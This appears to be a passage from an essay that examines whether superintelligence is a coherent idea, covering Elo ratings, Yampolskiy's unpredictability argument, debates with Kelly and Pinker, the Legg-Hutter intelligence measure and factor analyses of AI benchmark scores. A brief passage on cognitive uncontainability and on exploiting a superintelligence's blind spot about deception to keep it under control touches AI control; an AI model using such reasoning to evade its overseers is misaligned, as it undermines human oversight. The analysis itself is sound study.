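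Chess players have a formula for such beliefs. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, gives every player a rating. A player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or positions, so somebody who doesn't know how a knight moves can use it to forecast the result.

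A player who moves at random is also unpredictable, but loses. Arbital makes this comparison exact with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about either program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

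The difference builds up because a single blunder can lose a game. If a tenth of RandomBlue's moves are blunders, it has only about a 1.5% chance of getting through forty moves without one. You can't tell from the probabilities on your list how well Deep Blue's moves work together, and you can't look far enough ahead to find out.

Surprising moves by the two programs also affect your chances differently. RandomBlue has probably drawn a bad move, which helps you, whereas Deep Blue has probably found something you missed, which hurts you. *Expected Creative Surprises*, another 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, describes this latter kind of unpredictability as quite unlike that of noise, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes.

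Even experts, though, may not be able to tell from a single move which kind of surprise they are seeing. According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, professional Go players thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was making mistakes. They expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory early. AlphaGo was playing only to win, which didn't require such a lead. Its continued wins showed that the odd moves were good.

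This adds to the doubt about premise 2 that Bostrom's paper-clip machine raised. Someone worried about a storm doesn't know whether it will hit, but someone who plays a far better opponent for money can be nearly certain of losing it, even without knowing how. The same kind of certainty would be welcome if a superintelligence had a goal that was good for people.

A sceptic can fairly reply that we may not know what a superintelligence wants. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can drive there. Without that knowledge, he couldn't predict the destination either. Arbital replies that we might still recognise some of the means a superintelligence uses. If we found an alien machine that gathered and distributed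 energy very efficiently, we could infer that somebody had designed it well for some purpose, without knowing which. That is still a prediction, but a far less specific one than "the car will reach the airport". To the extent that people fear a superintelligence because its goals are unknown, premise 2 is right.

### Pinballs and thermostats

Several readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that being able to predict an outcome, but not the steps leading to it, had much to do with intelligence. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether gravity was "really such a genius".

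Another reader found a good test for telling the cases apart. In a simplified pinball machine, knowing the chance of each bounce going left or right is enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom. Knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict that he will win, because a random player could have the same chances. One also has to know that he is trying to win. The cases also differ when something gets in the way. If somebody blocks the hole, the ball stops against the obstacle, whereas a driver who finds a road closed will take another.

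The thermostat is a harder case. One reader noted that if he sets it to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are there. He saw nothing mysterious in this, since every control system works that way. He is right that a system can reach its target by unpredictable steps without being cleverer than the person watching it.

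The thermostat is unpredictable because the observer lacks information, not because the thermostat has greater skill. Someone who knew the outside temperature and the number of guests could predict every click of the switch. Most of the unpredictability in the drive to the airport also comes from ignorance, since the passenger has never seen the city. In a chess game, the weaker player can already see the whole board, so there is no more information about the position that could help.

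Greater skill doesn't always make a system unpredictable, either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the game. It adds that an AI system less competent than people overall might still surprise them if it searched for solutions in areas that people handle badly. Surprising behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of superior intelligence.

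### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove that superintelligence must be unpredictable. He means that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even if they know its final goals.

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
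3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The contradiction arises only if the person can predict every decision, so the proof rules out at most perfect prediction. A club player who correctly guesses 39 of a grandmaster's 40 moves hasn't become a grandmaster, because the move he missed may be the one that won the game. People might still predict 99% of what a superintelligence does, and all of it in some situations, such as when the rules of a game leave only one legal move.

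Making the same decisions as a superintelligence also doesn't always show equal intelligence. If a superintelligence were trained to refuse every request, a child could predict its answers and give the same ones. Yampolskiy presumably has in mind a system that is using its abilities, and with that condition his argument comes close to Arbital's point about Deep Blue. Even then, someone with a copy of the system and a faster computer could predict its decisions without understanding them by running the copy first, though this would require running a superintelligence.

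He accepts that predicting a result is different from predicting the steps. He writes that Deep Blue's developers could predict only that it would try to win, and it did win. He also allows that people may learn to predict a system's overall outcomes with some statistical certainty.

This fits badly with his suggestion that we should expect surprise in proportion to the gap in intelligence. Suppose there are 20 legal moves and a beginner thinks each is equally likely. The beginner's surprise at the move played is then log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, whether the opponent is a decent club player or the best program. Beyond a certain point, the moves stop getting more surprising as the gap widens, while the result keeps getting easier to predict.

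Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This conclusion also assumes that a system is safe only if people can predict everything it does. Someone playing Kasparov through a website that transmits only legal chess moves can't predict his moves, but can be confident that none of them will empty a bank account. Yampolskiy quotes a similar example from chemistry, where we know the rules well enough to say that even an arbitrarily clever agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Guarantees like these depend on how well people understand the domain the system acts in. People understand chemistry much better than human psychology, and any system that talks to people acts on their psychology.

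## Whether "more intelligent" has an exact meaning

Yampolskiy's proof assumes that one mind can be smarter than another. Some sceptics deny that this comparison has a definite meaning when it extends beyond people. If they are right, superintelligence is an incoherent concept, and premise 3 of the complication argument, that "intelligence" names nothing exact, seems well supported.

Cegłowski complains that "general intelligence" changes meaning with context. It can mean humanlike reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of how people behave, fluency in language or success at predicting the future. He also distrusts the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that any sufficiently smart being could emulate a duller one. He says we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, so we don't know whether it is a quantity anyone could maximise. Perhaps, he suggests,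 the human level is a compromise, and anything much smarter would sink into existential despair or spend its time in contemplation.

Switching between these meanings leads to bad arguments, such as concluding that a machine can design better machines because it is fluent. But the claim that a machine would outdo people at everything on Cegłowski's list doesn't rely on this ambiguity, though it may be false.

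Superintelligence doesn't require a maximum level of intelligence. One being can be smarter than another without one, just as 7 is larger than 5 even though there is no largest whole number. The suggestion that a much smarter being would despair might be true, but it is about what such a being would be like, so it only makes sense if "much smarter" already means something.

Cegłowski is right that nobody has a scale that runs from worms to superintelligences. IQ isn't one, because its scores are based on how rare a result is. Testers set the average at 100 and each standard deviation at 15 points, so a score of 135 puts somebody in about the top 1%. Fewer than one person in 10⁴⁰ would reach the IQ of 300 that Barak imagined, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so that number means very little, as does "twice as intelligent". But people can often make sound comparisons without a scale.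 If one tennis player beats another every time they meet, she is the better player, even though nobody can say whether she is twice as good.

### Many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, makes a more specific objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium. He criticises Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a single line, with small animals at one end and geniuses at the other, and asks where on it we should put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. Zoologists have found many differences in how animals think, but no single measure that ranks them. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

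Even if intelligence consists of several different skills, one system can still be more intelligent than another. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. The author readily admits being vastly worse at the job than every major-league centre fielder, because they are all far better at each of these skills.

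One system dominates another if it does at least as well in every domain compared and better in at least one. This comparison doesn't require deciding how much one domain counts against another, such as throwing against running, but it leaves many pairs unranked. A squirrel is better than a person at remembering where acorns are buried and worse at algebra, so neither dominates.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also compares intelligence to strength in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and so on. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, because one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. People don't conclude that "strength" is meaningless. Similarly, Einstein was more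 intelligent than a toddler, even if nobody can say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

Alexander treats a concept like strength as a bundle of useful correlations. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped in a fight, he would accept that the word was worthless. These correlations also affect how often one person dominates another by being better at every ability. If ten abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two people picked at random would beat the other at all ten would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Kelly would then be nearly right in practice, though the rare cases of dominance would still be meaningful.

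Human abilities are related. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the scores follow a bell curve, one of two random candidates will beat the other on both parts about three times in four, compared with half the time if the scores were unrelated. The correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands is only slightly higher, at 0.76. Researchers have to measure whether the abilities of machines also rise together, because human correlations can't establish that.

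A reader of the Princeton post raised a better objection than Kelly's, asking whether we know the component skills of intelligence as we know those of a centre fielder. We probably don't, but we can still compare two systems by what they achieve. Baseball scouts could rank players by the runs they save and score, even if they didn't know which skills produced those results.

Kelly also argues that a general mind can't beat specialised ones, because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once. He expects that no single entity will do everything better than we do. This prediction about what people can build makes sense only if "better" has a meaning. The trade-off may well be real, in which case a general system would lose to a calculator at arithmetic and to a dedicated chess program at chess. But Bostrom's definition compares the system with people, who also lose to both machines.

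### As many intelligences as goals

In a June 2022 exchange with the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win under professional rules would be stupid for a team trying to lose, and may be stupid under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and he expects better and better gadgets but no superintelligence.

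Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence. Instead he gave an example that he thought almost everybody would accept, an AI system that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. If these systems would become the leading intellectual force on Earth, he argued, whether anyone can achieve superintelligence is now a question for engineers, not philosophers.

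Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, Einstein thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker doubted that producing such advice in seconds would count as superintelligence. He also doubted that faster thinking would speed up science as much as Aaronson imagined, because experiments take time.

The remark about politics is a fair criticism of the single Einstein, because a fast physicist with ordinary political judgement would not greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. The criticism is weaker against the whole group, which Aaronson could enlarge with sped-up diplomats and economists. Such a group would still have limits and might give bad advice about world peace, but it only has to give better advice than people do.

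Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. When Aaronson and Pinker resumed their debate in July, Aaronson (2022), in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, passed on a question from his friend Sarah Constantin: since Pinker has defended *g* himself, why shouldn't it extend beyond the human range?

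Pinker compared *g* to the overall rating that a consumer magazine gives to cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good sound systems, but nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extending the rating upwards. He also said that if superintelligence meant a very high score on IQ tests, it arrived in the 1970s, when short programs could recall strings of digits far better than any person. This is a good argument against using IQ to measure machines, because a test that predicts many other abilities in people may predict very little about a program written to pass it.

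He then clarified that by "incoherent" he meant not coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". Anyone can define superintelligence, he wrote, just as anyone can define a miracle, a perpetual motion machine or a square circle, and we could even recognise one if we saw it. He compared it to Superman, whose powers we can all list although no physiology could produce them.

Aaronson pointed out that a square circle and a perpetual motion machine are impossible in different ways. A square circle is a contradiction, so nobody could recognise one, whereas we know what a perpetual motion machine would be even though it breaks the laws of physics. If superintelligence is like the machine, the concept is coherent and the remaining dispute is about what is possible. This is a considerable retreat from Pinker's initial claim that "general intelligence" is meaningless.

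Pinker is partly right. Calling a system intelligent doesn't explain how it works, just as horsepower, to use his example, is a meaningful variable but doesn't explain how cars move. An engineer needs to know about pistons to build a better engine, but horsepower is a good guide to which of two otherwise similar cars will accelerate faster.

### The average over all problems

Pinker's point about goals and environments resembles the no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. Roughly, no method of learning or searching does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally.

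A guessing game shows why. Somebody hides a sequence of 0s and 1s, and a player guesses each bit before seeing it. If every sequence of a given length is equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time on average. This is because half of the sequences that match the bits seen so far continue with a 0 and half with a 1, even if those bits are a hundred 0s in a row.

The same thing happens to somebody searching for the highest point in a landscape where every arrangement of heights is equally likely. The heights already seen give no information about the heights ahead, so walking uphill is no better, on average, than walking downhill.

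If real problems were like this, "more intelligent" would have no general meaning, because a method that won on some problems would lose by just as much on the rest. But then a person would also be no better at solving problems than an earthworm, and a doctor's predictions would be no better than a horoscope's. Real landscapes have slopes, so the ground one step away is usually at about the same height, and walking uphill is usually a good way to find high ground. Most of the sequences in the guessing game are noise, because most long strings have no short description, but the problems people care about come from a world with regular laws, where the past is often a good guide.

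The theorems rule out a method that is better than all others no matter what the world is like. Calling one system more intelligent than another therefore assumes, at least implicitly, a range of problems and a view of which ones matter most.

### The Legg and Hutter measure

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, thinks nobody has given "more intelligent" an exact meaning. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), he writes that mathematics and computer science have no solid concept of intelligence that would let us prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test for it. In his view, people always stop calling things intelligent once they understand them, as they did with compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions and once counted as AI. He would rather discuss the computational hardness of problems, which has an exact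 theory.

Taken literally, his claim about theorems is wrong. Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed an exact measure almost two decades earlier, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Pinker's definition is similar, but he counts a separate intelligence for each goal and environment, while Legg and Hutter add them all up.

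In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent chooses actions, and an environment responds with observations and rewards. The environment determines what earns a reward, so it also sets the goal. In one of their examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. The measure itself includes only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1.

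The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The complexity of the agent itself doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

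Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all the environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5, and it would seem perverse to mark 58 as correct on an intelligence test.

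They also imagine a questioner who offers somebody twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Each yes earns a note until the thirteenth, when the questioner shoots the player. A dim player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive by luck. The measure can still rank the brighter player higher, because a game with a hidden trap in round thirteen takes more bits to describe than the same game without one.

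Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats them, scores higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to construct. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a person would score, and thought that some learning algorithms might do comparatively well. Because the measure can't place people, it is of little direct use for identifying what greatly exceeds them.

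Its more serious weakness is the choice of weights. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A has an expected reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, while agent B has 0.5 and 0.9. A's score is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or 0.116, and B's is 0.5/8 + 0.9/32, or 0.091, so A is more intelligent by this measure.

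But an environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, the computer whose programs we use to describe the environment. Chess has a very short description on a machine with a built-in command for playing it. Choosing a different machine could therefore swap the two complexities, and B would score higher.

| | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with complexities 3 and 5 | Score with complexities 5 and 3 |
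|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.128 |

Neither agent has changed. A difference of a few bits hardly matters to the Kolmogorov complexity of a long string. But in this measure the bits are in the exponent, so a difference of two bits changes a weight by a factor of four, and ten bits by a factor of about a thousand.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of reference machine can make a capable agent score lower than a useless one. For any agent, however capable, one can define an environment that never rewards agents that start with the same action as that agent, and gives full reward to all others. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short description that it receives 99.9% of the total weight. The capable agent then scores at most 0.001, while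 an agent that starts with a different action and does nothing useful afterwards scores at least 0.999. The capable agent could even be AIXI, if it was built for one reference machine and tested with another.

They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Hutter, who co-invented the measure, is an author of this criticism. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts the result with prediction, where a different reference machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. A predictor can recover from bad assumptions because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent with bad assumptions may never try the action that would correct them.

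Legg and Hutter had already admitted that rankings could change with the machine, though they expected only minor effects for highly intelligent agents if people kept to simple machines. A defender can answer that nobody would choose a machine as contrived as Leike and Hutter's, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Researchers could require that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard computer, but then they would have to choose the standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether, though it supports judging intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in many environments.

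So Legg and Hutter's formula gives many exact measures but no good way to choose among them. Adams is right that researchers have not agreed on a technical definition that they can apply to real systems. But he also describes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as "a lot smarter" than almost all of us, and readers know what he means. Doctors have no agreed scale of health either, but they can still say that smoking damages it. Adams wants a rigorous theory before anyone takes extreme measures, such as banning whole branches of research. Someone could agree with him about how much evidence such policies require and still accept that superintelligence is a coherent idea.

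### Counting bits

Yudkowsky proposed another measure in 2008, which avoids weighting environments. Take all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by the system's own preferences. Then find what share of them are at least as good as the one it brought about. Its optimisation power, in bits, is

log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one).

Suppose a librarian wants ten books in alphabetical order. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible arrangements is right, so putting them in that order counts as about 21.8 bits of optimisation power. If she leaves the last two books in the wrong order and considers nine arrangements at least as good as the result, the figure falls to about 18.6 bits.

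The number of bits depends on what counts as a possible outcome. If each of the ten books could also have been upside down, there are 2¹⁰ times as many arrangements, and the same correct shelf counts as ten more bits. The number is also a poor measure of difficulty. A child who turns a thousand coins heads up achieves 1,000 bits, while a mathematician who correctly answers a famous yes-or-no question after a lifetime of work achieves one, unless we also count the possible proofs.

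Another problem is finding out what a system prefers. A stone would have enormous optimisation power if it wanted to lie exactly where it is. We therefore need independent evidence of a preference, such as a driver taking another road when the first one is closed. If the stone stays wherever somebody kicks it, we have no reason to credit it with a goal.

These problems make it hard to compare a librarian with a chess player, but they matter much less when two systems attempt the same task with the same goal, time and materials. If one system's results are regularly in the top millionth of possible outcomes and the other's are only in the top tenth, the first is better at that task. Task-by-task comparisons like this are enough to establish dominance.

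### What Bostrom's definition requires

An agent that dominates the others also ranks first under any positive weights. For example, an agent C with an expected reward of 0.95 in both toy environments scores 0.148, even if the environments' complexities are swapped. C beats A and B under any other positive weights too, so people who disagree about how much each environment matters can still agree that C is the best of the three.

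Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents would ever act differently, some environment leads them to the point where they differ, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. A mild example would be someone who pays only people who fail an arithmetic test.

But people who worry about superintelligence don't have the millionaire's test in mind. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that some agents do better than AIXI in our environment on Earth because they start out knowing a good deal about it. Google's self-driving car would do worse than AIXI in environments that had nothing to do with driving, but you would much rather ride in it than in a car driven by AIXI. Bostrom's definition similarly restricts the comparison to "domains of interest".

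Within those domains, a superintelligence must do much better than people almost everywhere. Unlike dominance, this condition allows a few exceptions, but it requires a large margin elsewhere. It doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, a maximum, or a way to weigh skill at physics against skill at poetry. "The largest number" refers to nothing because no number could fit that description, but a machine that outdid the best people by a wide margin in every science, profession and game would plainly fit Bostrom's description of a superintelligence. A sceptic can still say that "intelligence" has no unique scale, but premise 3 holds only if there is also nothing definite in the claim that one system can outdo another across a stated range of tasks.

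"Virtually all domains" is still vague in several ways, including how to count domains. Suppose a machine beats people in nine domains out of ten, and the tenth is craftsmanship. If we divide craftsmanship into ten separate crafts, the same machine now wins in only nine domains out of nineteen.

The definition also leaves open which humans the system should be compared with. A system might outdo any single engineer and still be unable to design an airliner, which takes thousands of engineers. It could surpass the average adult long before it matched the best specialists, let alone a large company. "Greatly" has no fixed threshold, and the result may depend on how much time and money each side is allowed to spend.

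Some machines could clearly be more intelligent than people even if the term has vague borders, but the exceptions could matter a great deal. Two machines might both exceed people in virtually all domains but have different weaknesses. If one were worse than people only at judging wine, that wouldn't make anyone feel safer. If the other were worse only at recognising when somebody was deceiving it, people might be able to use that to keep it under control.

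## Whether abilities rise together in AI systems

People who are good with words are usually good with numbers too, which is one reason it helps to know that somebody is intelligent. Machines needn't be like this, since a pocket calculator is superb at arithmetic and can do nothing else. If AI systems gained every skill separately, a machine would reach superintelligence only after its makers had supplied thousands of skills, and calling it intelligent would tell us little about it. But if many abilities rise together, a system's scores on some tests are evidence about how it would do on others.

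### How to find a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single general ability, the *g* that Pinker and Aaronson argued about, to explain why people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. Ilić and Gignac note in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) that the average correlation between two such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

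Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain correlations between abilities. They apply principal component analysis, a closely related method, to AI models in the same way.

1. Give many models the same tests, and rescale each test so that its scores have the same average and spread as the others.
2. Find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. This is the first component. If all its weights are positive, a model with a high value does well across the board, and researchers call the component a general factor.
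3. Remove the first component, find the next one in what remains, and repeat.
4. Compare each component with those that random data of the same size would produce, and keep only the ones that are clearly larger.

Researchers then report how much of the variance (a measure of how much the scores differ) the first component explains. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

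(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The first principal component explains 20% of the variance in five unrelated tests, because each test contributes a fifth of the total. It explains 60% for five tests with correlations of 0.5, but only 51% for forty tests with the same correlations. A short list of tests therefore makes a general factor look stronger. Strict factor analysis also excludes variance specific to a single test, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

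### One factor or three

The first studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but the researchers concluded that three factors described the results better than one. They called these factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and together the three explained 82% of the variance.

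The factors were related, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, but they didn't always rise together. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word of a text. However, 29 models is a small sample for this method, and the three-factor description fitted the data rather poorly.

Ilić and Gignac studied a much larger sample of 591 models using 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a single general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

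The abilities of language models appear to be more strongly correlated than those of humans, but nine of the twelve tests came from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. Three of the tests, covering general and professional knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the two studies partly to tests that don't cover enough of the relevant abilities.

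Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). The researchers thought this showed a weakness in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing, and built new tests of more basic abilities.

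### Bigger, newer models

Schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are usually older and have had more lessons. AI models' scores on different tests can rise together for a similar reason. A new model has usually had more computing power, more data and better training than one from three years earlier, so it will probably do better on almost any test, even if the abilities behind the tests are unrelated.

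Size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is substantial but leaves most of the differences between models unexplained.

To see how much of the general factor is due to progress over time, a researcher can subtract from each model's score the score expected of a typical model released on the same date, then repeat the analysis on what is left. Krakauer (2026) did this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance before the adjustment and 77% after it. The general factor didn't disappear, though the sample of models and benchmarks is very small, as Krakauer acknowledges.

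*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used more tests and more recent models. It covered the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard in July 2026. A configuration is a model at a particular effort setting, so some models appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks with many steps, and the rest include academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the work-like benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

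When Zhu extracted three factors, the first explained 74.5% of the variance that the tests shared. Adjusting for release date reduced this to about 60%, still more than half. The adjustment probably removes too much, since newer models may score better because they have more of some general ability.

Zhu also predicted each work-like benchmark from the other eleven. With the linear methods that worked best, three factors gave slightly better predictions than one, but with methods based on decision trees, one factor did better than three. The safest reading is that there is one large common factor, plus smaller patterns that are hard to identify.

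Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as companies specialise. On five benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released in the next six months. But each group had just seven models, and Zhu's correlations show that a strong common factor was still there two years later.

Removing the general factor from test scores tends to make the remaining correlations negative, even when no ability improves at the expense of another. Krakauer found that most of the correlations were negative after he removed it, with an average of −0.24, and he also argues from this that improvement in one area comes at the expense of another. Suppose a teacher subtracts each pupil's average mark from all of that pupil's marks. A pupil who is now above zero in history must be below zero in some other subject, even if studying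 history did no harm to the pupil's other work. With five equally weighted tests that vary by the same amount, the average correlation after this subtraction is about −1/4, which is almost exactly what Krakauer found, so his result is no evidence of a trade-off. Burnell's finding about instruction training is better evidence, because it links a gain and a loss to something that developers did.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

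Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has turned the common factor into a single score. It first checked how similarly benchmarks rank models. Across about fifteen benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out the method. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is

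1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 20 points higher should score 88%.

A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. This puts models on the same scale even if they took different tests, just as a chess federation can rate two players who have never met if they have opponents in common. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

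Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one number per model fits the real scores well, which is evidence that AI systems have a general ability. The existence of the index alone isn't evidence, because the formula would also assign a number to a calculator or a chess program. When Epoch applied principal component analysis to the same data, the first component explained about half of the variance. That is less than in Krakauer's study, but Epoch had many more benchmarks. Epoch also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

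These results count against premise 3 of the complication argument, that "intelligence" doesn't refer to anything exact. If a single number summarises how well a model does at science questions, programming and puzzles, that number measures something definite about the model, whether or not we call it intelligence. But the number is less exact than it looks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because the size of the index's steps depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so we can't conclude that a rise from 130 to 140 adds as much ability as a rise from 140 to 150.

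Epoch also found a second component, on the edge of what chance might produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers to carry out tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague immediately recognised the pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models, and the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models.

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect.

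The gap later narrowed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that by May 2026, the mathematics scores of two recent Claude models were within a point of their general scores. But Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly, so this doesn't settle whether abilities rise together. A better test would be whether models' general scores predict their results on a task unlike anything in their training data. People outside the companies can't easily run this test because they don't know what the training data contained.

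The difference between the two worlds matters for forecasts. In a deep world, a system could turn out to be good at things nobody had trained it to do. In a contingent world, its makers would have to pay for each new ability, and progress would slow if the money ran out. But they could still end up with a system that outperforms people at almost everything.

### No single ladder

Even with a strong general factor, models don't always fall into a single order, because two models can each beat the other on some tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index. But in OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Both models could use tools.

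Even when abilities are strongly correlated, we should expect that one model often won't beat another at all of them. If twelve abilities all had Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 with one another, and scores followed a bell curve, one of two randomly chosen models would beat the other at all twelve only about four times in ten. This would be much less likely for two leading models with similar overall scores.

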